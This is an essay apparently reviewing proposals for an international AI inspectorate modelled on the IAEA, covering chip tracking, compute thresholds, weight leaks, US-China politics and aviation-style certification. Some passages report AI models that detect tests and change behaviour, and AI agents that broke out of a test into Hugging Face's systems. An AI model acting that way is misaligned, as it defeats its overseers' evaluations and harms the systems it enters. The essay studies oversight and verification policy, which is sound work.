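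Companies already use location checks. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia told some cloud providers outside the United States that they must run its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department. It covers more than 100,000 chips and uses signal delays and server data, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). In this case, one government is checking its own exports with the manufacturer's help, but a treaty would need a system that rival governments also trusted.

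A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some kind of check on exported chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said Nvidia staff had privately agreed they could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would also accept "periodic" site audits in place of tracking. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, makes the sound objection that predictable visits give smugglers time to move chips. By comparison, the IAEA usually gives a day's notice of visits under an Additional Protocol.

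**Undeclared sites.** Satellite photographs, electricity data and infrared images of waste heat can reveal a large data centre, but not what it is computing. Climate simulations also draw a lot of power, and Ansari found no published error rate for detecting AI training from power data. A developer may not need one large site either, since start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) over ordinary internet connections between continents. Scher and Thiergart would therefore put more effort into tracking chips from the factory than searching for hidden buildings. If a chip registry opened late, inspectors would first have to find the chips already sold.

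States would also use their own satellites and signals intelligence, which arms-control treaties call national technical means. In the Uppsala database, all ten clauses protecting such surveillance from interference come from bilateral treaties, so a multilateral AI treaty with such a clause would have no precedent there. Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, which need little new technology. Their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

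Krawec's public database would help here too. The IAEA's system collects news, trade announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts compare them with what states have declared. An AI version could gather model releases, patents and data on hardware shipments. It would never be complete, but a research group could start building it without waiting for a treaty.

### Harmless work, better algorithms and copied models

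The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think this makes AI harder to inspect than chemical weapons, since sarin has no civilian use. Uranium is a fairer comparison because it also fuels power stations, but the IAEA can check how enriched it is. Ordinary reactor fuel would need much more enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, while chips need no conversion to switch from civilian to weapons work.

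Supporters of compute controls reply that inspectors would check the work. Software can already distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic, according to research that Ansari cites. That result comes from cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the software against people who disguise their work. Telling training from other computing also doesn't establish whether the training is dangerous. A compute threshold partly avoids this problem by applying the same checks to every very large run, whatever its purpose. But a threshold leaves out small devices, and Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, sees severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI in areas such as weapons.

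The threshold is a bigger worry. Physics sets how much plutonium a bomb needs, but 10^26 FLOP is a guess about when models become risky. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, the number of chips needed would fall from 29,000 to about 3,600 after three years and 900 after five.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel regularly revise the compute threshold, using standard tests to see when models reach a given ability with less compute than before. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission update its threshold without the full Parliament's approval. Revision would keep the threshold current, but each cut would bring more sites and more ordinary research under inspection. Compute thresholds work best on the first developers to reach a new level of ability, because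 the compute used in the largest training runs has doubled about every six months. They work much less well on developers who follow a few years later.

Some followers won't need to train a model, because they can copy one. A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are stored in a file. At two bytes per number, a trillion weights take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. Once a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall or fix every copy, and users can remove the data that shows where a copy came from. Nuclear accounting doesn't work for such copies, because it assumes that material that arrives in one place has left another.

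Any useful control must therefore come before release. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring the building closely. An agency could also require tests before a developer publishes a model. Chip controls would still help somewhat after a leak, since running millions of copies takes a lot of hardware, but they would do little to stop one group from running a single copy.

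Models can become more capable after the inspected training run ends. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on a narrower task, typically needs less than 1% of the original compute. A model can also do better on a hard problem when its operator gives it more computing time to answer. Developers can use a large model to teach a smaller one, which may stay below the threshold. Nuclear safeguards follow fuel after it leaves the reactor, and an AI agency could likewise keep checking models in use. This would require monitoring inference, the everyday running of a model, which is spread over many more machines and customers than training. Ansari found no comprehensive plan for governing inference.

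### Judging the model itself

Some recent AI models can detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, a difficulty that inspectors weighing uranium don't face. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight assumes an overseer who can independently evaluate the thing overseen, and that this assumption fails as an AI system's abilities outgrow the overseer's. In Rost's view, even full access to a model's weights and training logs would not solve the problem. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis, based on a comparison of six existing arrangements that Rost alone rated.

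Recruiting inspectors would add to the problem, because an AI agency would be hiring from the companies it inspects at a fraction of the salary. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

One reply is to limit inspectors to confirming that a developer ran an agreed test on the right model and reported the result honestly. Some Nvidia chips have a secure mode that could help, because it can block code that both sides haven't approved and keep each side's secrets from the other. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions of this soon, though they doubted that existing chips would withstand a determined government. They also suggested that an AI system trusted by both sides could carry out the evaluation, but inspectors would then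 have to judge that system. Baker and colleagues accept that confirming a model passed a test does not show that the test measures the danger.

Inspectors could also look at how a company handles its own warnings. August (2026) says in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that OpenAI staff had seen warning signs for weeks before outsiders learned of the Hugging Face break-in. August, a professional AI auditor, wants independent audits to cover testing environments as well as released products. August starts each audit by asking for records of near misses, such as a system opening files it had no reason to read, but most of the audited organisations don't keep any. An inspector can check such records without being cleverer than the model.

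## Would states accept such an agency, and is the IAEA the right model?

The United States rejects international control of AI. China supports a UN role in general terms, but its published proposals do not offer to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. An agency that could inspect the most capable developers is therefore not politically feasible for now. That could change, so it also matters whether such an agency would work if governments agreed to it. Critics of the model can find plenty of evidence in the IAEA's record in North Korea and Iran.

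### Inspecting the leaders

The IAEA conducts nearly all its inspections in states without nuclear weapons, but an AI agency would have to start with the United States and China.

At the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, US President Donald Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI and said his government would watch the technology through the Department of Justice, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He had already called the threat to humanity's survival a "hoax" on social media, as Roytburg (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. Trump objects to foreign authority over American companies, but his government does test frontier models. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for evaluating them.

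China's documents are more favorable to international bodies. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which its foreign ministry published in October 2023, supports talks within the UN on creating an institution to govern AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered to host it in Shanghai. But the Initiative also asserts that every country has an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes "exclusive groups" and coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain, a complaint about American chip controls. It does not mention inspectors entering Chinese laboratories. Like the United States, China did not join the September 2026 leaders' call.

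So far the United States and China have preferred to deal with each other directly. At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions of the agreement, which nearly match, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" and the Chinese State Council writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

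In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced this in an interview, where he also said that American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions no means of checking the promise.

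The first plan for international control of nuclear technology failed over a similar problem. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would give up their bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Boudreaux and colleagues, concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and that the NPT became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. Beijing could object to Altman's US-led forum or Belfield's proposed ban on chip exports to uncertified countries for the same reason the Soviets objected to the Baruch Plan.

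In CyberScoop's July 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the political scientist Robert Trager put the objection more broadly. He knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit a technology that they thought vital to their security and could not replace with other weapons.

Supporters can reply that Washington and Moscow eventually admitted each other's inspectors, including at missile factories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued similarly in September 2026 that Cold War rivals had accepted the need to manage a shared existential risk, as 정 (2026) reported in *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다*. This is a good reply to the claim that great powers never accept inspection, but it supports the IAEA model less, because the superpowers inspected each other's weapons under bilateral treaties, with their own inspectors. A US-Chinese deal on AI might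 well work the same way, leaving a Vienna-style agency to monitor only other countries.

### What joining would buy

Most states come to the IAEA for technical help. "They're in it for the carrots", Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop. Such benefits can still persuade states to accept more inspection, even when they come from a supplier country instead of the agency. After the United States signed a civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia, Grossi said that Riyadh was preparing to give the IAEA more powers of verification, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA set to win more investigative powers into Saudi Arabia's nuclear program*.

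Chips are the closest equivalent for AI, and Belfield's treaty would use them as a threat. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" proposal, which Hatz discusses, adds a reward. Its members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and restrict supplies to countries that stay outside. China would be hard to tempt with chips. The best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence is the H200, and Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of them as the country tries to build its own.

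An agency could also offer access to models. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that members could use very capable models for scientific discovery, but not to make biological weapons. Since the models would run on the provider's computers, the provider could cut off a member that broke the rules. But companies already sell access to most people who want it, and anyone can download an open-weight model for free. Robichaud saw no obvious market failure for an agency to fix. Access would be more valuable if governments began to hold back the strongest models. According to Roytburg, the Trump administration has already stalled the release of one, Anthropic's Mythos.

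Some governments don't want to rent AI from a great power. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the General Assembly that nobody wanted to be a vassal, and proposed that countries pool money and computing power to build an advanced open-source model, 정 reports. A shared laboratory would be a more substantial benefit than discounted access to someone else's product. But it would also give every member an advanced model, which is the kind of spread an inspectorate is meant to prevent.

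None of these offers would do much for the United States or China, which already have the chips and the models, or are building them. But an agency could give each of them reliable information about the other. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argues that if auditors confirmed that every large developer met some minimum safety standard, nobody would have to "completely throw caution to the wind" to keep up. He thinks such a standard is possible because hardly anyone wants AI to go rogue or to make biological weapons easy to build. The offer appeals only to a government that worries more about its rival's carelessness than about losing its lead. Trump told the UN that America was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay there, ABC News reports.

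### When a state cheats

North Korea shows how little detection may achieve. It declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium to the IAEA in 1992. Excellent laboratory work on inspectors' samples indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted, so it probably had more than it had declared. The agency asked to visit two undeclared sites, North Korea refused, and the Board of Governors reported the case to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the plutonium programme from 1994. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the NPT days later. It tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors returned in 2007 and had to leave again in 2009.

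Iran's case is less one-sided. An opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in 2002, the IAEA investigated, and the Security Council imposed sanctions from the end of 2006. Those sanctions helped produce the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme and far more inspection. The United States left the deal in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to the limits.

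In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel attacked the next day. *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reports that Iran has since kept inspectors out of its enrichment sites but let them visit others, such as the Bushehr power plant. The IAEA last estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60% in mid-June 2025, enough for ten bombs at 42 kg (one "significant quantity") each.

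A second US-Israeli campaign followed in 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that assigned the IAEA to supervise Iran's nuclear material, but Grossi said in July that inspectors still could not return to the bombed sites. He had "reasonable grounds" to believe the uranium was still there, because satellites had shown no large movements, according to RIA Novosti's *Рафаэль Гросси* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump at UN* (2026) reports that in September Trump was still threatening to annihilate Iran if it didn't make peace.

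Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, adds two cases from the OPCW, which inspects for chemical weapons. In 2021 the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges for violating the chemical weapons treaty, but Russia backed Syria in the Security Council, where tougher measures failed. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and no official OPCW investigation followed. Wasil concludes that an agreement cannot replace the support of national governments, and that even a good one will have periods of weak compliance. Wasil still wants agreements on AI, because they would only need to last long enough to buy time for safety research, perhaps a few decades.

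Brundage, writing during the June 2025 war, reached a similar view. He pointed out that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings on Iran, yet bombs were falling anyway. He supports an IAEA for AI and thinks computing supply chains are easier to watch than nuclear ones, since there is only one TSMC and one ASML (the Dutch maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines), compared with nine nuclear powers. But he describes a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could measure Iran's enrichment, but the United States and Israel still apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon. Similarly, an AI inspector might track the ten largest data centres and never learn that a company had switched off an important safety feature because it slowed research.

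The usual reply is that detection has value even when the agency can't punish anyone. It gives other governments a shared set of facts and time to act on them. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, who oppose the nuclear model for AI, themselves credit the IAEA with helping to reverse several violations, with North Korea as the exception. That was in 2023, and they counted Iran as a success "thus far". How much time detection buys depends on a simple difference:

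time to respond = time from violation to danger − time taken to detect it

Under the 2015 deal, Iran would have needed about a year to produce enough material for a bomb, a period Brundage calls the breakout time. Inspectors could visit its main enrichment plant daily, so governments would have had most of that year to react. Brundage thinks the breakout time for some AI developments could be hours or even seconds, though he also allows for months. If a developer needs ten days for a forbidden training run and inspectors come once a month, the run may end before they arrive. Punishment can also take a long time, and Iran was sanctioned more than four years after it was exposed. Detection without punishment is of very little use against fast violations, though it still helps with slow ones such as the stockpiling of undeclared chips.

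### Hiroshima and the 2026 incidents

Critics also say that the nuclear regime needed a catastrophe and many years to develop. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and states first signed the NPT eleven years after that. Even the quickest part, from Eisenhower's speech to a working Statute, took more than three and a half years. If Altman's forecast of early superintelligence within a couple of years is close to right, negotiators working at that pace would finish too late.

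However, fear of the bomb had less effect than this account suggests. Hatz cites work by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe on the years from 1944 to 1951, when governments seriously discussed plans for international control that would normally have looked extreme. The Baruch Plan failed even though it was proposed less than a year after Hiroshima. A shock can make governments briefly willing to consider radical ideas, but they still have to agree on what each of them will give up.

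AI had its own shocks in 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic and Google have also disclosed safety incidents. On 12 September Amodei asked AI companies to slow down and to give independent evaluators complete access. Roytburg reports that Altman and Elon Musk publicly backed him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the fears overblown. According to the newsletter of Anthropic co-founder Clark, about 1,337 employees of Western AI companies, some of them senior, asked the US government to help pace AI progress.

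Governments have responded with modest steps, including a Security Council meeting, a leaders' statement and the US-Chinese incident channel. A break-in at a software company frightens specialists more than it does voters, and Trump dismissed the warnings that followed. The Cuban missile crisis may be a closer parallel than Hiroshima. Within a year, it led to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, which let the two enemies talk but gave neither any right to inspect the other.

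The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and by late October a treaty was in force that obliges countries to report nuclear accidents whose effects may cross a border. The IAEA receives the reports and passes them on. So governments can bring a nuclear treaty into force within about six months when a disaster has already crossed borders and the treaty only obliges them to share information. Altman's request for fast incident reporting also involves only sharing information, and governments could probably grant it years before they agreed to inspections.

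Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher then on OpenAI's board, told CyberScoop in 2023 that such discussions might be "ahead of their time". She expected more political will once AI clearly threatened civilisation, but made the case for acting sooner by asking, "Do we have to wait?" Governments' actions in 2026 suggest that they will do something before a catastrophe, though so far they have done much less than Toner had in mind.

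### A different kind of technology

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, an article for the British think tank Chatham House, rejected the analogy. Nuclear weapons need rare materials that leave measurable traces, so controlling the materials controls the weapons, whereas AI is software with thousands of ordinary uses, and developers give much of it away. They also argued that the world had seen what nuclear weapons do, but that there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. Talk of extinction, they argued, was drawing attention away from harms to minorities and people in poorer countries.

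The argument about evidence is weaker now than it was in June 2023, when nobody could point to AI agents breaking out of a test and into another company's systems. An incident like that doesn't prove that AI could destroy humanity, but it does make loss of control a practical concern. The argument about materials has held up better, although it barely covers chips. Afina and Lewis accept that training can require huge investment and supercomputers, but argue that the finished products spread everywhere. That is a strong objection to inspecting AI in general, though a weaker one to an agency that would watch only the few sites capable of the largest training runs.

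Grossi, who heads the IAEA, also has doubts. In a July 2026 interview, he said he was "not a big fan" of what some people call AI governance. He thought events in Russia, China and the United States were too complex to "put all this in one bag" and pretend to manage it. He wanted a practical approach with some common criteria and close work with the leading companies, comparable to the IAEA's work with Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation. The headline of RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026) presents this as opposition to global control of AI, which slightly overstates the remarks quoted in the article. Common criteria and minimum guarantees from companies are close to what the weaker proposals would require. Grossi was also running for UN secretary-general, and the United States, China or Russia could veto his candidacy,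 so he had reasons to avoid proposing inspections of them.

Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports a similar opinion from Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, who thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because states would struggle to control the technology's spread.

Hatz found the same complaints throughout the academic literature. Two apply to the IAEA itself, which has had trouble getting its findings enforced and depends on governments agreeing about the danger. A new agency would have both problems even if it chose its instruments well. The complaints that AI is intangible, is useful for everything and comes from private companies apply mostly to looser proposals, in which inspectors would monitor AI wherever it is found. In the reviewed works, Mauricio Baker argues that checks on AI could become about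 as manageable as checks on nuclear arms if inspectors concentrated on chips and governments prepared the methods early. Governments can require companies to admit inspectors, so private ownership is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Published model weights remain a problem even for an agency that concentrates on chips.

Hatz thinks critics misunderstand why researchers compare AI with nuclear technology. Researchers use nuclear history to describe rivalry precisely, learn what failed, and open bold ideas to discussion, none of which requires AI to resemble uranium. This is a fair defence of studying the IAEA but not of copying it, because someone could learn from the Baruch Plan's failure and conclude that nobody should build an inspectorate for AI. Hatz also selected works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so the sample leaves out researchers who thought the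 comparison was not worth making.

### Certifying regulators instead

Critics of the nuclear model usually want a different kind of international body. Afina and Lewis suggest regulating AI products as the US Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, with audits and staged release. Internationally, they prefer a scientific body like the UN's climate panel, or an expanded role for the International Telecommunication Union, whose members regularly meet to revise the rules on radio frequencies. The UN has since created a scientific panel on AI. Regular revision of the rules would suit a technology that changes quickly, and the nuclear system has little experience of revising rules this way.

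The most developed alternative comes from civil aviation. Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues set it out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave companies and individual AI projects to national regulators. It works in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
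2. Each country writes the standards into law and has its own regulator enforce them.
3. The international body audits the country's system and decides whether to certify it.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified ones, and may also refuse to sell them specialised chips.

Aviation already works roughly like this. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each government supervises its airlines, and national regulators inspect the aircraft. Other countries impose the penalties. If the US Federal Aviation Administration decides that a country's oversight falls below the international standard, that country's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. This penalty doesn't require a Security Council vote, so it can't be vetoed.

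This design deals with several of the objections to an IAEA for AI. Foreign inspectors wouldn't enter American or Chinese laboratories, which makes consent easier, and even rich states want the reward of access to other countries' markets. Belfield's agency, which would also certify national regulation, borrows much of the idea. The weakness is that everyone has to trust the national regulator. The FAA had delegated part of its safety work on the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. China grounded the 737 MAX before the United States did. Countries could keep a similar right to refuse an AI product, but an import ban would come too late if a model escaped during testing.

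Market pressure also works best on small countries. Few governments could afford to shut out products that rely on American or Chinese AI, and both countries could retaliate. The plan covers only civilian AI, much as the 1944 treaty on civil aviation leaves out military aircraft. A government could therefore keep its most dangerous project outside the system by giving it to the military.
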